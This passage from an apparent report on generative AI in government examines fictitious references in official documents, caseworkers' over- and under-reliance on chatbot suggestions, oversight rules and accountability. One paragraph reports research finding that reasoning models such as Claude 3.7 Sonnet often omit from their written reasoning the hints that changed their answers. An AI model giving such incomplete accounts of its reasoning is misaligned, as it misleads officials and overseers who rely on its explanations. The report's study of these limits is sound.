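| Short email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
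| Excel analysis | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Presentation slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |

Copilot users wrote more accurate summaries than non-users in less than a third of the time. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between three people and two. The officials also knew what to look for, because the task asked for the main similarities and differences between two reports. Summarising an interview is harder when the important issues are not yet clear.

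On the Excel task, officials using Copilot were slower and less accurate, but the diaries suggested that it saved time on data analysis. People may overestimate how long a task would have taken them without Copilot, or the set task may have suited Copilot less well than their normal work. The groups were too small to determine which explanation is right.

About 22% of diary respondents had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact. Another 43% had not, and the others were unsure, gave no answer or had not used it. These figures do not measure how often outputs contain hallucinations, and they leave out any errors that users believed. Staff reported spending less time on checking in 48% of the cases where Copilot transcribed or summarised a meeting, the most common use. Only people who attended the meeting can compare the summary with their memory of it. Some users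 admitted that they did not check every output, for example when they weren't going to share it.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The cross-government report presents a clear gain, but the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. Both evaluations covered the same tool over the same period, so the results differ mainly because the evaluators asked different questions. In the cross-government survey, the evaluators asked each person for a single estimate of time saved and treated it as the benefit. The department subtracted unused and additional work from the time saved, scored finished outputs and asked colleagues without Copilot whether they had noticed any improvement, which they had not.

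In the cross-government survey, users reported saving about nine minutes on communication tasks such as scheduling meetings. The department's adjusted figure for scheduling was a loss of more than half an hour, though it was based on only 14 cases.

The two findings are compatible. An official who saves 26 minutes may use them for a walk, as some of the department's interviewees did, or for valuable work that is hard to measure. The department also acknowledges that productivity was not a key aim and that it collected little data on it. Its result is therefore weak evidence that Copilot does not improve productivity, but a stronger reason not to count self-reported minutes as money saved, especially if they leave out the time spent correcting errors found later.

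### Invented references in official documents

Drafting gives a model more freedom to invent than summarising does, because there may be no source text to check the draft against. References are especially prone to invention because a model easily learns their format, while the details of a particular article are arbitrary facts, like birthdays. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of five details right, independently of the others, the whole reference is right only 59% of the time.

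South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet had approved it for public comment, and withdrew it 16 days later. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and said they had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). At least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. According to Scroll.in, no government had previously withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations.

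Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports what officials told a parliamentary committee in May. It shows that many people can handle a false reference without checking it.

1. **Source material.** Officials used a document from Chile, translated from Spanish, as background. The department's director-general called it the source of the references, but did not confirm that the fictitious ones had come from there, because the investigation was still under way.
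2. **Editing.** Two officials later acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft. They had not disclosed this at the time.
3. **Internal review.** The department's checks did not flag any of the references.
4. **Approval.** Cabinet approved the draft for public comment, and the government published it.
5. **Outside readers.** An organisation called Article One wrote to the minister about problems with the draft on 24 April. News24, a South African news site, reported the fictitious references the next day.

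A chatbot may have invented the references during editing, or officials may have copied them from another document. In the second case, disclosing the use of ChatGPT would not have revealed the problem, but checking the reference list would have. Malatsi argued that institutions should build systems to check what staff submit rather than rely on disclosure. He also accepted that the failure went beyond the two officials the department had suspended.

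In May, the department planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, with help from seven unpaid outside experts. By September, the planned date had slipped to March, according to Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

Governments also receive false references from consultants. Deloitte wrote the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), a report on the system that enforces jobseekers' obligations, for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. It contained dozens of incorrect citations, including some to works that do not exist. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review processes. The firm repaid A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee. The report was corrected in autumn 2025 and again in February 2026.

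*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes another Deloitte report, on a shortage of nurses and doctors in a Canadian province, that cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. Real names make fake references harder to spot, because a reviewer who recognises the researcher may not look up the study.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a US federal judge found the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on sources that do not exist. According to Crosscheck, the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. Asking a chatbot to support a sentence that is already written makes an invented source more likely, particularly if no real one exists. But a nonexistent source does not by itself prove that someone used AI, since people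 also misremember and invent references.

Checking whether a source exists is easier than finding an omission in a summary. If six of the South African draft's 67 references were fictitious, a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six. Looking up 20 would have raised the chance to 89%. Checking all 67 at three minutes each would have taken less than three and a half hours. The reviewer needs to use a library catalogue or the publisher's website, because a chatbot without search may confirm a reference that it invented.

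Even a complete check of this kind leaves two problems. A real article may not support the sentence that cites it, and a reviewer can only find this out by reading the article. A draft may also contain an invented figure with no reference, which leaves the reviewer nothing to look up.

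## What happens when officials check the output

Anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists. Most of what officials check takes more judgment, and they can make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Let *e* be the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the official catches and corrects, and *h* the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. After her review,

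$$\text{final error} = e\,(1-c) + (1-e)\,h$$

Suppose an official reviews 1,000 answers about a heating grant that a language model has drafted. She corrects 60% of the wrong answers but makes 5% of the right ones wrong, perhaps because she applies last year's savings limit.

| Tool's error rate | Errors she misses | Right answers she spoils | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 35 | 15.5% |
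| 10% | 40 | 45 | 8.5% |
| 2% | 8 | 49 | 5.7% |

Her review halves the errors of the worst tool and nearly triples those of the best one, although she checks every tool's output in the same way. Review reduces errors only if the tool's error rate, *e*, is greater than *h*/(*c* + *h*), which is 7.7% here. If she changed only 1% of the right answers to wrong ones, the threshold would fall to 1.6%.

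An agency therefore needs to know how often its own staff make each mistake. Two American trials published in 2026 offer some evidence.

### The Los Angeles experiment

Gosciak and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps (SNAP). These caseworkers advise on a dozen or more programs but do not decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules. The questions were hard because they drew on mistakes that auditors often find in state agencies' decisions. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, chatbots or other help.

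A randomly chosen group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each one. Language models wrote the suggestions, and the researchers decided in advance how many would be correct, from 24 of the 45 (53%) to all of them. For each question, they picked the most helpful correct suggestion or, where they needed a wrong one, the most plausible. Fixing the accuracy keeps the results useful as models improve.

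The third column below shows the accuracy of the suggestions, averaged over the caseworkers in each group. This is also the score the group would have got if its caseworkers had copied every suggestion.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Suggestions right | Caseworkers' answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49% |
| Low quality (53–73% right) | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| Medium quality (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73% |
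| High quality (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76% |

Even low-quality suggestions helped, because the caseworkers found the questions so hard to answer alone. But every group given suggestions would have scored higher by copying them, and the gap grew from six points to 22 as the suggestions improved.

The suggestions did not significantly change how long people took, which was typically a little under 40 seconds per question. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

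### Wrong suggestions on easy questions

For 35 of the questions, Gosciak and colleagues could compare caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion, an incorrect one or none. The last column of this table, calculated from the other three, gives the accuracy a chatbot would need for its suggestions to do more good than harm.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed |
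|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, a right suggestion raised accuracy by only 10 points because most caseworkers already knew the answer. A wrong one lowered accuracy by 45 points, which means many people gave up an answer they would have got right on their own. On hard questions, few would have been right on their own, so even a poor chatbot could help.

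The figures for easy questions probably overstate the harm somewhat. There were only four such questions, and the researchers rated difficulty by how well the group without suggestions did, so a question was more likely to count as easy if that group happened to do well on it. However, the pattern also appears in three questions that the researchers chose beforehand and gave to every caseworker. Caseworkers got 58% of these right without help, 82% with a right suggestion and 25% with a wrong one.

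Wrong suggestions were especially damaging on the four questions where the right answer depended on the client's circumstances, such as age, disability or self-employment. Caseworkers got a third of these questions right without help, but only 7% when given a wrong suggestion. A wrong suggestion is probably hard to spot when it states a real rule that applies to a different kind of client.

### Right suggestions that went unused

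Once suggestions were more than about 80% accurate, further improvements brought smaller and smaller gains in caseworkers' accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The three-point difference between the medium-quality and high-quality groups could be due to chance. On hard questions, caseworkers given only correct suggestions still answered just 65% correctly.

The review formula shows how much this matters. Across the 35 questions, caseworkers answered wrongly 27% of the time after a right suggestion and 81.5% of the time after a wrong one. If a chatbot were right on 90% of such questions, the final error rate would be

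$$0.10 \times 0.815 + 0.90 \times 0.271 = 0.082 + 0.244 = 32.5\%$$

About three-quarters of these errors come from people not following correct suggestions. A wrong suggestion is far more likely than a correct one to result in an error, but there are nine times as many correct suggestions.

The same people both over-relied and under-relied on the chatbot because they could not tell good suggestions from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They followed a poor chatbot about as often as a good one. Whether someone accepted a suggestion depended more on how often that person had accepted earlier ones than on how good the chatbot was.

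Telling staff to trust the tool more or less therefore changes how often they make both kinds of mistake. Suppose a training course makes the official in the first example more trusting, so that she spoils only 2.5% of the right answers but catches only 30% of the wrong ones. With the tool that errs 2% of the time, her final error rate falls from 5.7% to 3.9%. With the tool that errs 10% of the time, it rises from 8.5% to 9.3%.

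The caseworkers in the experiment could compare each suggestion only with what they remembered, because they had no manual and the suggestions cited no sources. An official who can look up the rule would probably catch more errors if she took the time to do it. The experiment therefore does not show that agencies should stop reviewing output.

### What "40%" means, and the field pilot

Nava, the company that built the chatbot used in the experiment, reports the result as a relative gain. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, estimates that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy "by an average of 40%". This is the same result as the experiment's 21-point gain. Accuracy rose from 49.0% without suggestions to 70.4% with them, a relative increase of about 44%, or roughly 40%. A reader who took the 40% for percentage points would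 expect caseworkers to reach 89% accuracy.

The average also depends on how the researchers assigned people. More than half of those who saw suggestions received a set that was at least 96% accurate. Nava's real chatbot scored 85% on the experiment's multiple-choice questions and 76% without the answer options. For a chatbot in that range, the trend that Gosciak and colleagues fitted to their data gives a gain of about 16 to 21 points, or 32% to 42%. The average is therefore plausible for the real tool, though near the top of this range of gains.

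Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Use declined over time. Chen and colleagues found heavier users at sites where staff took an active part in training and managers kept encouraging them. Evidence that the chatbot made the work less burdensome was inconclusive. *Helping the Helpers*, Digital Government Hub's summary of the evaluation, goes further and states that the tool reduced learning costs.

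About 40% of respondents would actively recommend the chatbot. Its Net Promoter Score, which is that share minus the share who were unenthusiastic, was 11, so about 29% were unenthusiastic.

Use was voluntary, and Nava PBC lists several reasons why people did not use the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that it existed. Others preferred official websites or wanted local information that it lacked. Some worried that its rules were out of date and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer. Others felt they already knew the answer, and the experiment suggests that on easy questions they often did not need to ask.

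Low use also limits the benefit. If a caseworker handles 20 questions a week and consults the chatbot on one, a 21-point gain on that question raises her overall accuracy by about one point.

### The Colorado trial

Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado decide claims with the evidence in front of them. If a worker and her former employer disagree about why she left, the adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. Asking the right questions can save weeks of correspondence and help prevent a wrong decision. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe how they worked with the state's labor department to build and test a tool that drafts these questions.

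The tool used two small language models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the researchers trained further on past claims. One model suggested topics, such as an accusation that the worker had slept on a night shift. The adjudicator picked topics or added her own instructions, and the other model drafted questions for her to edit. To protect claimants' data, the tool ran entirely on the agency's own secure system, so it could not use the most capable commercial models.

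Eight adjudicators worked on a sample of 200 past claims from people who had left their jobs voluntarily. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without. They handled about ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool. One adjudicator was promoted and left the trial early, so it produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

Six quality reviewers and senior managers from the agency then made 1,598 comparisons, each between two question sets for the same claim. The sets included the adjudicators' drafts, the questions the agency had originally sent, and some questions the model had written with no human editing. The reviewers and managers did not know who or what had written each set. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real preference.

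| Comparison | Pairs | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference (*p* = 0.37) |
| Adjudicator with tool or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with tool (*p* < 0.001) |
| Model alone or original questions | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, the rest equal (*p* = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone or original questions | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26%, the rest equal (*p* = 0.001) |

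The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which is indistinguishable from zero. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complicated claims the adjudicators used the time they gained for editing. Drafts written with the tool contained slightly more questions (4.3, compared with 3.8 without it).

Even so, all eight adjudicators called the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved time.

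Magesh and colleagues found little sign of over-reliance or under-reliance. Adjudicators left the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded nearly all of it only 1% of the time. Reviewers' preferences show that the edits improved the drafts. These findings are weaker evidence than the Los Angeles results because nobody planted errors to test whether adjudicators would catch them. Adjudicators may have left a draft unchanged because it was good or because they did not read it closely.

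Even so, people improved the output in Colorado and made it worse in Los Angeles. The Colorado adjudicators knew their subject well and had the claim file on the screen. They were also improving a set of questions rather than choosing one right answer, so a partly good draft was still useful.

### Why the tool beat past practice but not its users

If Colorado had compared the model only with the state's past questions, it would have seen an apparent improvement, though not a statistically firm one. That and the favorable user ratings might have persuaded the state to buy the tool. But adjudicators working without the tool also did much better than past practice. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

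- **Expertise.** The eight adjudicators may have been better than the average colleague who had written the original questions. The agency chose them partly by interest, availability and managers' preference, and they were relatively experienced.
- **Working conditions.** They had no backlog pressing on them, and the test screen brought the relevant details of each claim together.
- **Being studied.** People often take more care when they know that someone is watching their work, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect.

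The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, which lead to different decisions. If expertise explains the result, the tool may help new staff more than it helped these eight adjudicators. Results from two of the eight weakly support this. They said that the model often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Without the tool, their drafts had been worse than their colleagues', and with it the gap disappeared. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool could make adjudicators more consistent, but two people are too few to establish this.

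If working conditions explain the improvement, the agency could get much of it from a better screen or a smaller backlog, without a language model. If the adjudicators took more care because they were in a study, both groups would probably take less care in ordinary work.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. But in their own comparisons, reviewers favored the adjudicators working alone over the model working alone, which suggests the model performs slightly worse. The trial also covered only the draft questions and did not measure whether better questions led to faster or more accurate decisions.

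### How reliance changes with use

An official who checks every line in her first week with a tool may check very little after six months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects:

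- The **immediate effect** is the change when someone uses the tool for the first time.
- The **habituation effect** is the further change as she gets used to it.
- The **global effect** is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, which compares long-term users with people who have never had the tool.
- The **skilling effect** is the difference between someone who has just lost the tool and someone who never had it.

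Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 10 points in the first week, but officials then check its output less and the gain shrinks to 4 points. The immediate effect is +10, the habituation effect is −6 and the global effect is +4. A one-week trial would make the tool look more than twice as useful as it is. If the officials then work without the tool and score 3 points lower than colleagues who never used it, the skilling effect is −3, and the agency has become dependent on its supplier.

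The effect can also be positive, which may matter for the Colorado result. Adjudicators there switched between weeks with and without the tool. If an adjudicator learned from the tool to ask about a topic she used to overlook, she could keep asking about it in the weeks without it. That would make the two sets of drafts more alike and hide some of the tool's benefit. The researchers could check whether the adjudicators' unaided drafts improved after their first week with the tool.

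Wang and Baiocchi recommend that some people use the tool throughout a trial, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times. They developed the method for tools that recommend a single decision, but they expect the same behaviour with language models. An agency that introduces a tool office by office could follow much of this design at little extra cost.

### The argument against relying on human oversight

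Governments often answer doubts about a tool by promising that a person will make the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) studied 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made by a tool alone, some stress that officials may override the tool, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

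Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically in ways that make outcomes worse, such as detaining people recommended for release. "Meaningful" oversight usually requires officials to understand the tool, consider all the evidence and have the power to override the output. Judges already have that power. Experiments have found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and that training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it.

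It is also inconsistent to adopt a tool because it does something better than an agency's staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. A Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score has a purpose only if it changes some decisions, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. The asylum summaries raise the same problem, since the Home Office relies on caseworkers to read all the evidence regardless.

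Green's main conclusion from this is that oversight policies can legitimise flawed tools. If officials can't catch the errors, requiring them to check falsely reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to buy a poor tool. It also shifts blame onto the officials who use the tool. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green argues that the people who chose and supplied the system were more responsible than the detectives who used it.

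The two trials support part of this argument. The Los Angeles caseworkers could not judge the quality of the suggestions, and on easy questions they often gave up right answers for wrong ones, so an agency could not rely on them to catch a chatbot's errors. But they did better with the chatbot than without it, so a tool can be worth using even when its users are poor at checking it. The Colorado adjudicators improved the model's drafts, which suggests that experts with the evidence in front of them can provide useful oversight. Green's evidence is also mostly about risk scores and facial recognition, and officials can't check a prediction that someone will reoffend the way they can check a drafted letter against the rules.

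Neither trial tested whether oversight policies lead agencies to adopt worse tools or avoid blame. Before agencies adopt a tool, Green wants them to publish evidence that it improves decisions and that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public approval. The Los Angeles experiment is the kind of evidence he asks for. He does not want to remove human review or ban algorithms altogether.

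### Better interfaces

One reply to Green is that officials would check better if the tool made checking easier. Nava PBC says its chatbot quotes its sources directly so that caseworkers can see the rule in context. A quotation gives the official new information, so it could help her catch more errors and change fewer right answers to wrong ones. But it could also make her trust every answer more, even if she doesn't read the quotation. Gosciak and colleagues cite research in which citations increased people's trust, and are now studying whether citations also increase accuracy. They found little evidence that general warnings help, and such warnings can also put people off accurate answers.

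Officials could use well-calibrated confidence scores to decide which outputs to check more closely, but the scores help less when the same questions are hard for both the official and the model.

Officials could also record their own answers before seeing the tool's, which Green counts among the more promising methods. This would probably help them catch the tool's mistakes on easy questions, because an official who has written down the right answer has a reason to stop and think when the tool disagrees. But doing the whole task themselves first uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save.

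Neither trial compared interfaces, so neither shows that these changes work. The closest thing to evidence for them is the Colorado screen that put each claim's details in one place, which may be one reason adjudicators did so well even without the model.

### Sampling audits

An audit checks a random sample of finished cases in depth. Federal and state teams already do this every quarter for unemployment decisions, and the Colorado trial used the agency's quality team. Audits can't protect a claimant whose case is not in the sample, but an agency can use them to learn whether its staff do better with the tool than without it.

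In the Los Angeles and Colorado trials, an agency that asked only its users would have learned little about how well the tools worked. The Los Angeles caseworkers' opinion of the chatbot was almost unrelated to its accuracy. In Colorado, all eight adjudicators found the tool useful, though it had no measurable effect on speed or average quality.

An ordinary audit finds the errors that remain after review but doesn't show how many the official caught. An agency can measure this by giving staff old cases with known errors planted in the output, as the Los Angeles researchers did with their suggestions. If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Including correct outputs in the same test shows how many of those staff wrongly change. If the cases are closed, planted errors that staff miss don't harm claimants.

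### Review concentrated on doubtful cases

An agency could also have officials check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. For the tool that makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, suppose a warning signal flags 200 answers, 70 of which are wrong. The official corrects 60% of those 70 and spoils 5% of the other 130, as before.

| What she reviews | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final error rate |
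|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | 60 | 45 | 8.5% |
| 200 answers picked by the signal | 42 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| 200 answers picked at random | 12 | 9 | 9.7% |

When the signal is good, the official does a fifth of the work and ends up with fewer errors, because she has fewer chances to change right answers to wrong ones. Her review hardly helps if the signal is useless.

Doubtful cases are often hard for people too. After a wrong suggestion, the Los Angeles caseworkers were right on 13% of hard questions and 30% of easy ones. If the official caught only 20% of the errors in the 200 flagged answers, the final error rate would be 9.3%. Flagged cases therefore need to go to someone with enough expertise and the time to consult the rules.

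Neither trial tested a warning signal. The Los Angeles results do support treating easy and hard questions differently, because suggestions helped most on the hard ones and did the most harm on the easy ones. The agency could show suggestions only when staff ask for them. Gosciak and colleagues propose dividing questions by their consequences instead, and suggest that caseworkers might not use a chatbot at all for questions such as eligibility.

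Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that three American states, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia, have invested in AI that analyses food stamp cases and flags possible problems for officials. These systems look for errors in cases generally, not only in a language model's output. States have a financial reason to use them, since most of those with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The national rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. A financial adviser quoted in the article warns that stricter checks could keep eligible people from getting help. A state would still have to audit a random sample of unflagged cases to find out how many errors its system misses.

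## Who answers for a wrong output

Some errors will get past the official who reviews the tool's output. The people affected may then want to know why the tool gave that answer, who should have prevented the error, and who will compensate them for the loss. These questions are harder to answer about a language model than about older government software.

### Tracing an answer to its cause

Suppose the 72-year-old woman with $12,000 in savings applies for the heating grant and the agency's software wrongly turns her down. If the software is a rules engine, a program that applies rules its programmers have written out, it might contain these lines:

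```
if age >= 75:
    eligible = savings <= 16000
else:
    eligible = savings < 10000
```

A programmer typed 75 instead of 70. Once someone spots the mistake, changing one number corrects every later decision. The agency can also search its records for applicants aged 70 to 74 with savings between $10,000 and $16,000, and write to everyone it wrongly refused.

A language model has no such line to correct, and nobody can identify the weight that holds the age limit. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in 2025 that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools, quotes this statement.

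An agency can still investigate if it has logged everything the model received. It might run the woman's question 100 times with an old news story among the retrieved passages and 100 times without it. If the wrong answer appears 40 times with the story and twice without it, the story is a large part of the cause, and removing it will help. But the agency can't easily find the other people it misinformed. Some people got the right answer even though the system retrieved the story for their questions, so staff would have to check the logged answers one by one.

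Asking the model why it refused her is less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an official who reads one explanation can't tell whether it is complete. A model might cite the savings rule in a refusal letter when a caseworker's leading question had changed its answer.

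People also give reasons that did not drive their decisions. Appeal bodies therefore ask whether the stated reasons justify the decision under the rules, and they can examine a model's draft reasons the same way. This works only if an official checks the reasons and adopts them as her own.

The supplier holds some of the evidence. The agency usually can't see the training text or the rewards used in training, and the supplier may have retired the model by the time a complaint arrives. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB, addresses part of this problem. It encourages agencies, "where practicable", to document a purchased system's limitations and the origin of its data, test the system in real conditions, and check that the supplier has not trained it on the test questions.

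The agency's own records may be missing too. *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from the US National Archives, explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. An output may become one if, for example, the agency relies on it in a decision or circulates it. Even then it may count as an "intermediary" record, which staff may destroy once they have created the next record. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. So if a caseworker has a chatbot summarise a file for her own use, whether she must keep the summary depends on how far she relied on it, which an investigator would need to see the summary to judge.

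### What three auditors could not measure

Software with readable rules can also go unchecked for years. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the chat services that the IRS offers to people with unpaid tax or missing returns. The chatbot gives preprogrammed responses instead of generating them, and people who need more help can move to a live chat with an IRS employee.

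The auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found responses that could be improved in 29 (14%), such as broken links and a tax form offered without instructions. They also typed 53 terms into its search box. For 44 of these, the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an insufficient response, and for some it returned computer code. The IRS says it has since corrected the links and responses. A similar test of a language model would be less conclusive, because the model has no fixed list of responses to check.

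TIGTA could not determine whether the chat services work. The IRS had set no performance measures, and its data were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed a maximum of three. For 2023 and 2024, the reports contained 635,684 outcome codes for 613,056 chats. TIGTA counted 54% of the chats as unresolved, including those that people abandoned before reaching an employee. The IRS leaves those out, which gives about 42%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the IRS also counts a chat as resolved when it ends in a referral to another department.

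The chatbot asks users whether its information was helpful and thanks them for feedback that will "help improve our service". IRS officials told the auditors that they do not collect or review the responses. If the IRS replaces this chatbot with a language model, it will have no sound baseline for judging whether the new one is better.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, allows staff to enter patient information into two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that there was no way to measure how widely staff used them for clinical work. The inspectors had to rely on indirect signs, such as an app where staff shared their prompts. Of the app's 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those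 were for writing clinical notes.

The VA also cannot identify which patient records a chatbot helped to write. When the inspectors searched its safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, they found no mention of AI. Chatbots could still have caused harm that the reports did not attribute to them, because the system had no category for AI and a nurse who finds a wrong dose in a note may not know that a chatbot drafted it.

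VA OIG illustrates the risk with a study of AI-written clinical documentation. The study found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The omission rate was 3.5%, and 17% of the omissions were classed as major. Major hallucinations and major omissions were therefore about equally common, at roughly 0.7% and 0.6%. The study did not test the VA's chatbots, and the VA has no equivalent figures for them.

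In response, the VA agreed to write rules for clinical use, consider stronger safeguards and add AI to its safety reporting. It aims to finish by April 2027.

The GAO audit of the IRS examined the agency's list of AI uses and its ability to manage them, not the accuracy of individual tools. The list grew from 10 uses in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, partly because the IRS added older projects late. For example, it began work on a system to identify possible insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. More than half of the entries (65) were sensitive or research projects that the IRS need not publish, so the public can't see them.

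GAO could not give a full cost for this work because the IRS's estimates leave out some staff costs, which could add more than 30%, and the cost of shared computer systems is hard to assign to a single use. GAO also could not show whether the spending served the agency's goals, because the IRS has no process for checking that. The IRS's research unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part-time, and the agency had not identified which skills it still needed. An agency with these gaps in records and staff will struggle to question a supplier's account of an error.

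### The duties in force

The main US rules come from OMB's memorandum. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum practices to these uses or stop them. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal.

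Small, time-limited pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on whether AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and agencies judge this for their own uses. The VA treats Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts notes, as high-impact. It did not treat its chatbots that way, although staff use them for similar notes, because its AI leaders thought of them as search engines. VA OIG rejects the comparison because chatbots write new text rather than finding existing pages. Its inspectors also used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents.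 They checked the output against the sources and concluded that their use was not high-impact, because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that, when the deadline passed, the VA had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Health and Homeland Security were among those that had not published updated inventories. The Department of Energy had changed two Copilot products at one of its laboratories from high-impact to not high-impact, which released them from the requirements. That change may have been correct for the laboratory's work, but the VA's experience suggests that a product's name is a poor guide to whether its use is high-impact, because one employee may use Copilot to tidy an email and another to write a patient's notes.

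Two later changes may narrow the rules' reach. In August 2026 the federal personnel agency advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). In October, Wilkinson reported that Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including its bans on particular uses (2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). OMB's conditions for waivers are much stricter.

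The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override the output. Authorities must assign oversight to trained staff with the power to act. Anyone significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

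The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. A supplier might claim this exemption for a tool that summarises benefit claims, though a summary that leaves out a disability could change the result. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these subjects until December 2027 at the latest. The dates in the 2024 text may therefore no longer apply. The proposal did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

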